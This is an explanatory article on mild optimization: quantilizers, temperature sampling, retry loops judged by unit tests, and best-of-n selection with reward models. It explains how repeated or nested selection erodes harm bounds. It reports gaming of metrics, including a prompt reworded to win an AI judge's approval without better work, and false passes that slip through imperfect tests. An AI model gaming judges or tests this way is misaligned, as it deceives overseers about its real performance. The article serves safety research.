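# Does repeating or combining mild samplers produce strong optimization?

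## Mild optimization and how selection pressure is measured

Mild optimization is an approach to building AI systems that improve on ordinary behaviour without pushing their measure of success as high as possible. A system that chooses among options ranks them by a score, which is usually an imperfect proxy for what people want. A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected score. A mild optimizer is designed to stop short of that, for example by drawing at random from the better options or by favouring high scores only slightly. One of the main proposals comes with a proof that it limits harm, but the proof covers only a single choice by the system. People also run a system again when the first answer disappoints, filter its output, or build it into a larger program. Whether the result is still mild depends on what the design limits and by how much.

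### Why stop short of the best score

Suppose an operator asks an AI to paint one car pink, and the score is 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 otherwise. The system can never be certain that the car is pink and will stay pink, so a maximizer keeps working after the paint has dried. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance, so the maximizer adds more coats, then cameras, then guards, and then uses whatever matter and energy will raise the probability further. Capping the score at 1 does not prevent this, because the expected score can always get closer to 1.

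The score in this example leaves out nearly everything people care about, such as the neighbours' property. Among ordinary plans the omission is harmless, since people who paint cars mostly leave the neighbours alone. It matters near the top of the ranking, where the plans with slightly higher scores involve taking other people's things. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models. If a learned score matches real quality only on a model's typical outputs, picking the top-scoring output is risky, because that output may well be untypical.

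*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a small practical case in which a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change. Wahi also notes that a score equal to the true value plus a constant is wrong everywhere but still ranks every option correctly, so no amount of selection on it does damage. An imperfect score therefore causes harm only if its errors are concentrated among the options that selection favours. Since designers rarely know where the errors are, they have a reason to select less hard.

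### Four rules for choosing

Every mild rule starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a sampler produces each option before any selection by score. It might describe what a human would do in the same position, or what a language model writes before anyone ranks its answers. The table shows the results of applying four rules to an invented base distribution for the pink car, with each option scored from 0 to 10 for how certain the car is to end up pink. The drastic last option would in reality have a base probability far below the 1% used here to keep the figures readable.

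| Option | Score | Base distribution | Maximizer | Satisficer (threshold 8) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | Temperature sampler (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the car alone | 0 | 30% | 0% | rejects | 0% | 0.02% |
| Brush on one coat | 6 | 40% | 0% | rejects | 0% | 9.5% |
| Spray on two coats | 8 | 20% | 0% | accepts | 0% | 34.9% |
| Hire a paint shop | 9 | 9% | 0% | accepts | 90% | 42.7% |
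| Seize the paint works and guard the car for ever | 10 | 1% | 100% | accepts | 10% | 12.9% |

The maximizer seizes the paint works every time. That option's base probability makes no difference to it.

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 8, it accepts both two coats of spray paint, which is what the operator had in mind, and the seizure. The rule sets no upper limit on the score and doesn't specify which acceptable option the system will take, so a satisficer may be mild in practice, but its definition doesn't require it to be.

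A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from those options in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it keeps the best tenth, which here consists of the seizure (1%) and the paint shop (9%), and picks between them at a ratio of one to nine. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the options in that distribution.

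A temperature sampler chooses each option with probability proportional to

base probability × exp(score / T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the sampler favors high scores. At a very high temperature, the exponential is nearly the same for all options, so the sampler draws from nearly the base distribution. As T falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring option.

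The quantilizer and the temperature sampler look similar in the table, but they respond differently to changes in the scores. Suppose a scoring error gives the seizure 20 points instead of 10. The quantilizer's column stays the same because the quantilizer uses only the ranking, which the error doesn't change. The temperature sampler now seizes the paint works more than 99.9% of the time. Whether a fixed temperature is mild therefore depends on the range of scores the sampler is given.

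### Taylor's guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described the quantilizer in 2015 and in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. Her motivating example was a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The main result, as MIRI's *New paper* summarizes it, is that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This bound covers any harm that the score leaves out, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

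The derivation is short. Write B(a) for the base probability of option a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a slice of the base distribution with total probability q and scales it up so that it adds to 1. An option wholly inside the slice therefore has Q(a) = B(a)/q, an option outside has Q(a) = 0, and an option that straddles the edge lands in between. So for every option

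Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

This is the ratio bound: no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now take any cost function c(a) that is never negative, multiply both sides by c(a), and add up over all options:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. That is the whole proof.

Conversely, a rule that keeps the cost bound for every possible non-negative cost must obey the ratio bound on every option. If it gave some option more than 1/q times its base probability, and all the cost fell on that option, its expected cost would exceed 1/q times the base distribution's. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score the ratio bound allows by giving the best option its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

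The quantilizer is optimal in the sense that no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee has a higher expected score. A designer who knows more can do better, for example by deleting the seizure from the list and maximizing over the rest if it is known to be the only harmful option. It does not help to subtract a penalty for unusual options from the score and then pick the winner, as some designs do. Such a rule still places all its probability on one option, and if that option had a base probability of one in a million, the rule makes it a million times more likely.

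The best q depends on how much unscored harm the options do. Suppose the seizure does 10 points of unscored harm and the other options do none. The base distribution has an average score of 4.91 and an expected harm of 0.1, for a net value of 4.81. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 has a net value of 8.37 minus 0.33, or about 8.0, and one with q = 0.1 has 9.1 minus 1, or 8.1. With q = 0.01 only the seizure is left, and the net value is 10 minus 10, or zero. As q shrinks, the score rises mostly at first and the harm rises mostly near the end, so a moderate q gives the highest net value of those compared here. But if the seizure does 1,000 points of harm, the base distribution has a net value of about −5 and the 0.1-quantilizer about −91. The guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's, so it is useful only when the base distribution's expected harm is small.

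The guarantee also requires that costs never be negative. Suppose two options each have a base probability of 1%, one with an unscored benefit of 1,000 points and the other with an unscored harm of 1,000, so the base distribution breaks even. If the harmful option falls in the top tenth by score and the beneficial one does not, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 100 points on average. MIRI lists among the known limits that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Real actions have long chains of good and bad consequences, and it is not obvious how often the good and bad nearly cancel as they do in this example. The guarantee covers only one choice at a time, so repeated choices need separate treatment.

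### Counting selection in bits

Selection pressure is how far a procedure moves probability away from the base distribution. A procedure that keeps the top fraction q applies log2(1/q) bits of pressure. Keeping the top half applies one bit, and keeping the top quarter applies two. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top tenth, so it applies log2(10), or about 3.32 bits.

This way of measuring optimization predates the quantilizer. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed finding the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process achieves, then taking log2 of one over that share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Yudkowsky's measure applies to the outcome, while log2(1/q) applies to the procedure that produced it,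 so the two can differ. If the 0.1-quantilizer draws the seizure, which only 1% of the base distribution matches, the outcome scores 6.64 bits although the procedure applied only 3.32.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two objections that bear on mildness. One was that the measure leaves out the number of trials. A single clever choice and a hundred blind draws can reach the same option with the same number of bits, though only the single choice looks like the work of a powerful optimizer. The other was that a low number of bits over outcomes is compatible with extreme means. For example, an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin should not land heads can never exert more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. This example doesn't apply to Taylor's construction, because its base distribution is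 over actions. Although "not heads" is a common outcome, building a structure around the sun is an extremely rare thing to do about a coin, and a quantilizer with a moderate q keeps it rare.

Temperature sampling has no cut-off fraction, so it needs a more general measure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a procedure with probabilities P(a) it is

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) · log2(P(a)/B(a)).

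This measure is the average of log2(new probability / original probability) across the options, weighted by how often the procedure picks each one. The 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of each surviving option by 10, so the average is again log2(10) and the two measures agree. For the temperature sampler in the table, the average is 1.52 bits.

The temperature sampler has an optimality property of its own. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the objective behind much of the training that adapts language models to human preferences: maximize the expected score minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the base model. The solution is the temperature formula, with λ in the place of T. One can see why by rearranging the objective (with natural logarithms instead of log2), for any procedure P, into

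T·ln Z − T·KL(P‖P*),

where P* is the temperature sampler and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add to 1. The first term does not depend on P, and the second is zero only when P equals P*. So the quantilizer gets the most score under a cap on every single ratio, and the temperature sampler gets the most score for a given average divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between training on an imperfect score and training on the true one. The bound widens as the errors grow and as λ falls, which fits the intuition that a lower temperature means harder selection.

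But KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one option has become far more likely. By this measure the temperature sampler is less than half as aggressive as the quantilizer, at 1.52 bits against 3.32, yet it raises the probability of the seizure by a factor of 12.9, while the quantilizer raises it by a factor of only 10. The discrepancy can be much larger. If a sampler moves 1% of all probability onto an option with a base probability of one in a billion, that option becomes ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.22 bits because the change affects just 1% of draws. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would keep the top 86% of the base distribution and could make no option more than about 1.16 times as likely.

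This matters when scores have heavy tails, meaning that extremely high scores are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. If the one-in-a-billion option has a score of ten billion, that 1% of probability adds a hundred million to the expected score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the general result that the measured score can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. Kwa and colleagues named this result "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target.

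A family of measures called Rényi divergences connects the two ways of counting. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the definition, which for a list of options reads

D(P‖B) = 1/(α − 1) · log2 Σ P(a)^α · B(a)^(1−α).

As its order α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios count for more, and in the limit only the largest one counts. For the temperature sampler in the table, the divergence rises from 1.52 bits at α = 1 to 3.69 bits, or log2(12.9), in the limit. For the quantilizer, it is 3.32 bits at every order. The paper on heavy tails finds that limiting a Rényi divergence instead of KL keeps the score from growing without bound, if the tails are not too heavy. For the ratio bound, this follows from Taylor's inequality. With a non-negative score in place of the cost, the inequality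 limits a quantilizer's expected score to 1/q times the score's average under the base distribution.

The ratio bound is therefore more informative for safety than KL divergence. It limits how much more likely a particular rare disaster can become, while KL divergence measures how much the system's behaviour differs overall.

### Two meanings of "strong optimization"

People who worry that a mild sampler may become a strong optimizer can have either of two outcomes in mind. A procedure may concentrate on the best options the base distribution can produce, which in the table means always seizing the paint works. Or it may find the best of all options, including those the base distribution never produces.

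Suppose there is a paint that never fades and would score 50, but nobody whose behaviour went into the base distribution has heard of it. Its base probability is zero. A quantilizer multiplies that probability by at most 1/q, and a temperature sampler multiplies it by an exponential, so it stays zero under both. Drawing more samples doesn't change this. As Wahi points out about drawing several answers and keeping the best, the base model produced every answer returned.

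The line is harder to draw for language models because they ordinarily give every permitted finite text some positive probability. In principle, the base distribution therefore contains the best possible text, and a procedure that reliably found it would be strong in both senses. Wahi therefore judges a procedure by what it can reach within a practical number of samples, rather than by what is literally possible. An option with a base probability of 2^−100 needs about 10^30 draws before it is likely to turn up. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling the letters of a book to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, which is possible but still hopeless after a trillion tries.

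Arguments that repetition turns a mild sampler into a maximizer usually establish strong optimization in the first sense, up to the limit of the sampling budget, but the alarm they raise depends on the second. This difference is reassuring about capability, since blind redrawing will not invent the unfading paint. It is less reassuring about safety, because the seizure already had a 1% probability in the base distribution, and a procedure that only concentrates on the best available option will find it. The first kind of strength is harmless only if the base distribution contains no option that is high-scoring, harmful, and reachable within the sampling budget.

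### Where the mildness can go

Selection applied outside the sampler can remove mildness even when nothing inside the sampler changes. A person or a program keeps some of the sampler's outputs and discards the rest. Often the selection uses a verifier, which is a test, program or model that checks whether a sample counts as a success. A verifier will sometimes give a false pass to a sample that does not do what people wanted. If someone redraws from the 0.1-quantilizer until an option scores 10, the process takes ten draws on average and always ends with the seizure. Each draw respects the ratio bound of 10, but the whole procedure makes the seizure 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the same factor as the maximizer's.

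The sampler can also produce a stronger optimizer. Its options may include writing a program, training a model or altering its own code, and one might be to build a maximizer and tell it to paint the car. A satisficer can choose that option if its expected score clears the threshold. Such a design can be reflectively consistent, meaning that its own criterion allows it to continue unchanged, without being reflectively stable, which would require the criterion to rank continuing unchanged above becoming or building a different kind of optimizer. A quantilizer is safer in this respect because its probability of choosing the option is at most 1/q times the option's probability under the base distribution. How much protection that gives depends on how often the people or programs behind the base distribution build maximizers.

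## An agent that resamples until a test passes

The simplest way to build a larger system out of a mild sampler is to rerun the sampler when it fails. A programmer asks a language model for a function, runs some unit tests (short programs that compare the function's output with the right answer on a few inputs), and asks again if any test fails. This loop applies selection pressure even though it doesn't rank the answers or look for the best one, and each draw is as mild as it would be alone. The amount of pressure depends on how rarely the sampler passes.

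### What the loop returns

Each round draws an option from the base distribution and runs the verifier on it. If the option passes, the loop returns it and stops. If it fails, the loop discards it and draws again from the same distribution, with no memory of the failure. (A loop that shows the model its earlier failures changes the distribution between draws, so the proof below does not cover it.)

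Write ρ for the pass rate, which is the total base probability of all the options that pass. For the loop to return a passing option a on try k, the first k − 1 draws must fail and the next must be a. The chance of that is (1 − ρ)^(k−1) · B(a). Adding up over all k gives

P(a) = B(a) · [1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + …] = B(a)/ρ,

and an option that fails the test has probability zero. The output is therefore the base distribution conditioned on passing. Now take a quantilizer that scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and set its fraction q equal to ρ. It keeps exactly the passing options and divides their base probabilities by ρ, so it has the same output as the loop. Kolb, in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for a research project, makes the same point about numerical scores: sampling on condition that the score reaches a threshold is quantilizing.

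Taylor's guarantee therefore applies to the loop, with a multiple of 1/ρ, or log2(1/ρ) bits of selection pressure. The loop also takes 1/ρ tries on average, so one that averages a thousand tries makes every passing option a thousand times as likely. If the sampler inside the loop is itself a quantilizer, the two factors multiply. This is why redrawing from the 0.1-quantilizer made the seizure of the paint works 100 times as likely.

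In Taylor's design, someone picks q in advance and can weigh the extra score against the extra harm. In the loop, q instead depends on how often the sampler passes the programmer's test, so nobody picks it and it shrinks as the task gets harder. The same model at the same temperature may act as a 0.5-quantilizer on a routine function and as a 0.0001-quantilizer on a difficult one.

The factor 1/ρ is a worst case, reached only when harmful options always pass the test. If harmful options make up a share h of the base distribution and pass at rate v, they make up h·v/ρ of the output. When harm is unrelated to passing, v equals ρ and the harmful share stays at h.

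The proof also counts only the harm from the option that the loop returns. That is fair if the discarded options were drafts that never left a sandbox, but if an agent tries each option in the real world, the effects of its failed attempts remain. It makes 1/ρ tries on average, so the expected harm of the whole run equals Taylor's upper limit of 1/ρ times the expected harm of a single draw.

### False passes on easy and hard tasks

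Let s be the chance that a single draw is a real solution and e the chance that it is a false pass, and suppose that every real solution passes. Then ρ = s + e. The loop divides both chances by the same ρ, so the share of false passes in its output is

e/(s + e).

Suppose one draw in 10,000 is wrong but passes the test, so e = 0.0001. On a task where one draw in 100 is a real solution (s = 0.01), the loop runs for 99 tries on average, which is 6.6 bits of selection, and about 1% of its answers are false passes. On a harder task with s = 0.00001 and the same test, it runs for about 9,100 tries, or 13 bits, and about 91% of its answers are false passes. Each draw is no more likely to be a false pass than before, but real solutions are now rarer than false passes, and the loop runs until it finds either one.

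A low false-pass rate, e, is therefore not enough to make a pass trustworthy. It must also be low compared with s, the rate at which the sampler solves the task. A false-pass rate of one in 10,000 is safe for a sampler that solves the task one time in a hundred. An operator who sees only that the loop eventually passed knows neither rate, but the number of tries gives a hint. A long run suggests that s + e is small, and false passes are then more likely to outnumber real ones.

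### A cap on tries

Suppose the loop stops after N tries and returns nothing if none of them passes. It can return option a only if it draws a at least once in those tries, which has probability at most N·B(a). The cap on tries therefore restores a ratio bound, with N in place of 1/q, however low the pass rate is. If returning nothing does no harm, the loop's expected harm is at most N times that of the base distribution. By the same argument, the chance of returning a false pass is at most N·e, which is 1% for 100 tries on the harder task.

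Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. In the notation used here, the chance that the loop returns a real solution within N tries is

(s/ρ) · (1 − (1 − ρ)^N).

The first factor limits the probability of success, however many tries the agent gets. The second is the probability that at least one try passes. Iyengar also proves that an imperfect test lowers the probability of success by at most N times its false-accept rate, compared with a test that accepts the same real solutions and nothing else. An imperfect test therefore works almost as well as a perfect one when there are few tries, but as tries increase, the probability of success approaches the limit set by the first factor.

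| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real solution per draw (s) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of a false pass per draw (e) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| No cap: real solution | 99% | 9% |
| No cap: false pass | 1% | 91% |
| 100 tries: real solution | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 tries: false pass | 0.6% | 1% |
| 100 tries: nothing | 36% | 99% |

The cap does not make the answers the loop returns more trustworthy. On the harder task, ten out of eleven are still false passes. The cap protects the operator by returning nothing 99% of the time, but only as long as the operator accepts that result. Someone who restarts the loop ten times has made up to 1,100 tries, which raises the bound on the chance of a false pass from 1% to 11%. To keep the bound at 1%, the cap has to include tries from earlier runs.

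The cap also makes the loop return nothing in over a third of runs on the easier task, where the uncapped loop would have been right 99% of the time. An operator who knew s and e would either let the loop run uncapped or not start it. The cap is useful because the difficulty of a task is usually unknown beforehand.

### How far retries carry a weak sampler

The usual measure of what retries can achieve is coverage, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k samples. Papers on code call it pass@k. If every task had the same solution rate s and the samples were independent, coverage would be 1 − (1 − s)^k. In practice, coverage rises more slowly with k because some tasks are much harder than others. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the mathematics set MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten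 tries would cover 96% of them. The measured solution rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Interest in retrying grew after Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, on five sets of mathematics and coding tasks. They took as many as 10,000 independent samples per problem, using the same prompt each time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the much smaller Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. For many models, coverage rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further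 gain of the same size took several times as many samples.

These gains require a way to tell which sample is right. On MATH, Brown and colleagues had no automatic test to run on new answers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. But when they used a majority vote or a learned score to pick the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

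Models have become far stronger since, and retries still change the ranking among them. On *CWE-bench* (2026), where coding agents repair security weaknesses in 250 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a solve rate 6.6 points below GPT-6 Astra's on a single try. With four tries it is slightly ahead, at 73.6% against 72.8%. Retries can only help on tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and over four attempts DeepSeek's model has 92 of these while Astra has 44. Astra gains more from retries on the video-game tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, where its solve rate rises from 37.9% on the first attempt to 62.1% within three. Most of that gain comes from the second try, which raises the number of solved tasks from 11 to 17, and the third adds one more. These percentages are rough because there are so few tasks.

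An agent can have high coverage and still be unreliable. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares the share of coding tasks that agents solve in at least one of three tries with the share they solve in all three, and the second share is often only a third to a half of the first. All these benchmarks use their own tests to decide which attempts succeeded. A user without such tests has to choose between the attempts some other way or accept the single-try success rate.

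### Tests that accept wrong answers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often unit tests let wrong programs through on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests, written later by other researchers, served as the standard of correctness. In one task, the function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

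Weaker models produced false passes more often than stronger ones. For some, the share of passing programs that were correct, s/(s + e), was lower than the single-try accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Retrying can raise a model's accuracy at most to s/(s + e), so these models cannot match GPT-4o's single-try accuracy with any number of retries.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1, subtracted a fixed penalty for each false pass, and gave a run without an answer a value of 0. When the penalty was four times the value of a solution, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the cost of computing. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. The best number varied a lot between models, and for the Code Llama and Command families it could be much higher when the penalty was small.

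The limit is this low because later passes are more likely to be false. On any single task the draws are independent, so the share of false passes stays the same from try to try. Across a collection of tasks it rises, because the easy ones pass early and drop out. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them on 87% of draws; the rest are hard and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, about 16% of the programs that pass on the first try are wrong, against 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the third try does more harm than good on average, so the best cap is two tries.

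Rao, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), where human experts checked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of accepted answers were wrong on problems where the first accepted answer came within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that judged the same answers found far fewer errors (24.4% and 12.6% in the hardest group), so an operator who audits a retry loop with another model may miss most of the wrong answers. The problem also affects training. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on accepted answers, drawing 16 samples per problem produced three times as many training examples as drawing two, but a slightly lower average score (20.7 against 21.7).

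One remedy is to add a second test that catches wrong answers the first one misses. Suppose that this test is independent of the first, catches 99% of its false passes and rejects no real solutions. On the harder task above, e falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and the share of false passes falls from 91% to 9%. But if the second test passes the same wrong answers as the first, the share stays at 91%. Iyengar finds considerable overlap of this kind between language models acting as judges. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges can then raise the share of false passes, because an answer that fools most of them passes nearly every time. Whether it does depends on how much the vote also helps correct answers. Voting among Iyengar's real judges had this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

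Tests that a model writes for itself have a related weakness. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks that come with a false premise. With a pool of 64 candidate programs, raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the system picked a wrong program when a right one was available. The tests were based on the same premise, so they left out the cases that would have exposed it. Even human-written tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can pass or fail the same program on different runs. An agent that resamples for long enough will therefore pass some of these tests by luck.

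### What the sampler never produces

Retrying cannot find an option with a base probability of zero, such as the unfading paint. If that paint were the only real solution, s would be zero. The loop would then run forever if the test were perfect, but an imperfect test would eventually let it stop, and every answer it returned would be a false pass.

Options that are rare but possible take more tries to find. A loop capped at N tries can make an option at most N times as likely as it is in a single try, so it supplies at most log2(N) bits of selection. Ten thousand tries give about 13 bits and a million give about 20, and each further bit requires twice as many tries. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per competitive programming problem from each of eight Pythia models, and none of the models solved any of the problems. They suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.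 Ten thousand failures on a problem suggest that the probability of success per sample is below about 3 in 10,000, though not necessarily zero, and that bound may be all that matters to someone paying for the samples.

Training raises the same question. Developers improve language models with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, an automatic verifier checks the answers, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. This resembles a retry loop, except that training stores the effects of selection in the model's weights. If that is all training does, the base model should solve the same problems without it, given enough tries.

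In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. In a separate training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) at 256 tries fell. A retry loop cannot lose coverage this way, because it raises the probability of every passing option by the same factor. Training changes weights that all problems share, so a gain on one problem can make a rare solution to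 another less likely.

The main objection is that the base models may have been guessing. When a verifier checks only the final number, faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number is a false pass, and a model given many tries will produce one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that coverage at high k partly measures such luck, and proposes counting only the problems on which at least a set proportion of a model's answers are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 tries. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and spot-checked its judgments by hand, so this result also depends on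 an imperfect verifier.

Guessing probably does not explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved in the GSM8K dataset, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They also saw the same crossover on code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely. Later work mostly supports a weaker version of their claim. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. It also found that longer training produced a modest but real gain in reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of coverage to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It offers a method to prevent the loss, but does not claim that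 the method adds solutions the base model lacked.

For the small and medium-sized open models in these experiments, retrying the base model could therefore achieve much of what training on a verifier added. Whether much longer training produces solutions that no realistic number of retries would find is an open question, which Yue and colleagues left to future work. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model stayed well above its own base model at every number of tries they plotted. Its new solutions came from the stronger model's distribution, and no amount of resampling from the weaker model would have supplied them.

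## Choosing the best of n samples by a learned score

A retry loop needs a test that an answer can pass or fail. Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no such test, so developers use a reward model instead. This is a language model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers to give any new answer a numerical score. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from the base distribution, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one.

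Choosing the best of n samples behaves much like a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The procedure always picks the highest score available, as a maximizer would, but it chooses from only n ordinary samples.

### How hard best-of-n selects

Best-of-n can return only an option it has drawn, so its ratio bound is n, as in a retry loop capped at n tries. Its expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, however wrong the reward model is.

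The exact probabilities depend on the ranking. Write F(a) for the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) for the chance that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than a with probability F(a)^n, so if no two options have the same score,

P(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n.

With n = 10, the pink-car program hires the paint shop 55.6% of the time, sprays on two coats 32.0%, seizes the paint works 9.6% and brushes on one coat 2.8%. The 0.1-quantilizer hires the shop 90% of the time and seizes the works 10%. Best-of-10 is less consistent because in 35% of runs none of its ten draws comes from the top tenth. Its average score is 8.7, compared with 9.1 for the quantilizer, but it seizes the works almost as often.

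The KL divergence has a simple formula when every single option is very unlikely, as with long texts. Let u be an answer's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes an answer at rank u about n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm of that ratio is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. For n = 10 it gives 2.02 bits, against 3.32 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

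This formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. Their paper gives the example of a fair coin with heads preferred, where best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 2^−n. Because the probability of heads can at most double, the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. In the pink-car example the true divergence is 1.88 bits. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice.

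### Filtering the winners again

Running best-of-10 ten times and then picking the best of the ten winners by the same score gives the best of all 100 samples. Repeating this whole process ten times and picking the best of those winners gives the best of 1,000. In the formula, each round raises F to the tenth power, so three rounds turn F into F^1000. Quantilizers nest in the same way, since the top tenth of the top tenth of the top tenth is the top thousandth.

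Each round has a ratio bound of 10 relative to its own input, and the three together have a bound of 1,000. Selection can add up this way without anyone planning it. A developer may filter a model's answers before a customer receives them, the customer's software may filter them again, and a user may pick a favourite from the rest. If each keeps one answer in ten by the same standard, the user ends up with the best of 1,000, although nobody compared more than ten answers. If their standards differ, the ratio bound is still 1,000, but no single score is optimized that strongly.

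Adding the KL divergences of successive rounds underestimates the total divergence from the base distribution. Each round of best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 2.02 bits from its input distribution, so three rounds add up to 6.07 bits. But the three rounds together are equivalent to best-of-1,000, which has a KL divergence of 8.52 bits from the original base distribution. Multiplying the ratio bounds for each round gives the correct overall bound.

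Training can hide how many samples the selection used. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs, and that several later methods train a model to imitate best-of-n. A model that imitated best-of-10 perfectly would need only one draw to match it. After three rounds of sampling ten answers and training the model to imitate the best one perfectly, a single draw would be equivalent to the best of 1,000 from the original model. A small n is therefore reassuring only if the model has not already been trained on outputs selected by the same score.

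### The score rises slowly and the bound rises fast

The table shows how selection strengthens as n grows. The last column gives the average winning score in standard deviations above the mean, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | Ratio bound | Upper bound on KL divergence (bits) | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
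| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11.8 | 3.9 |

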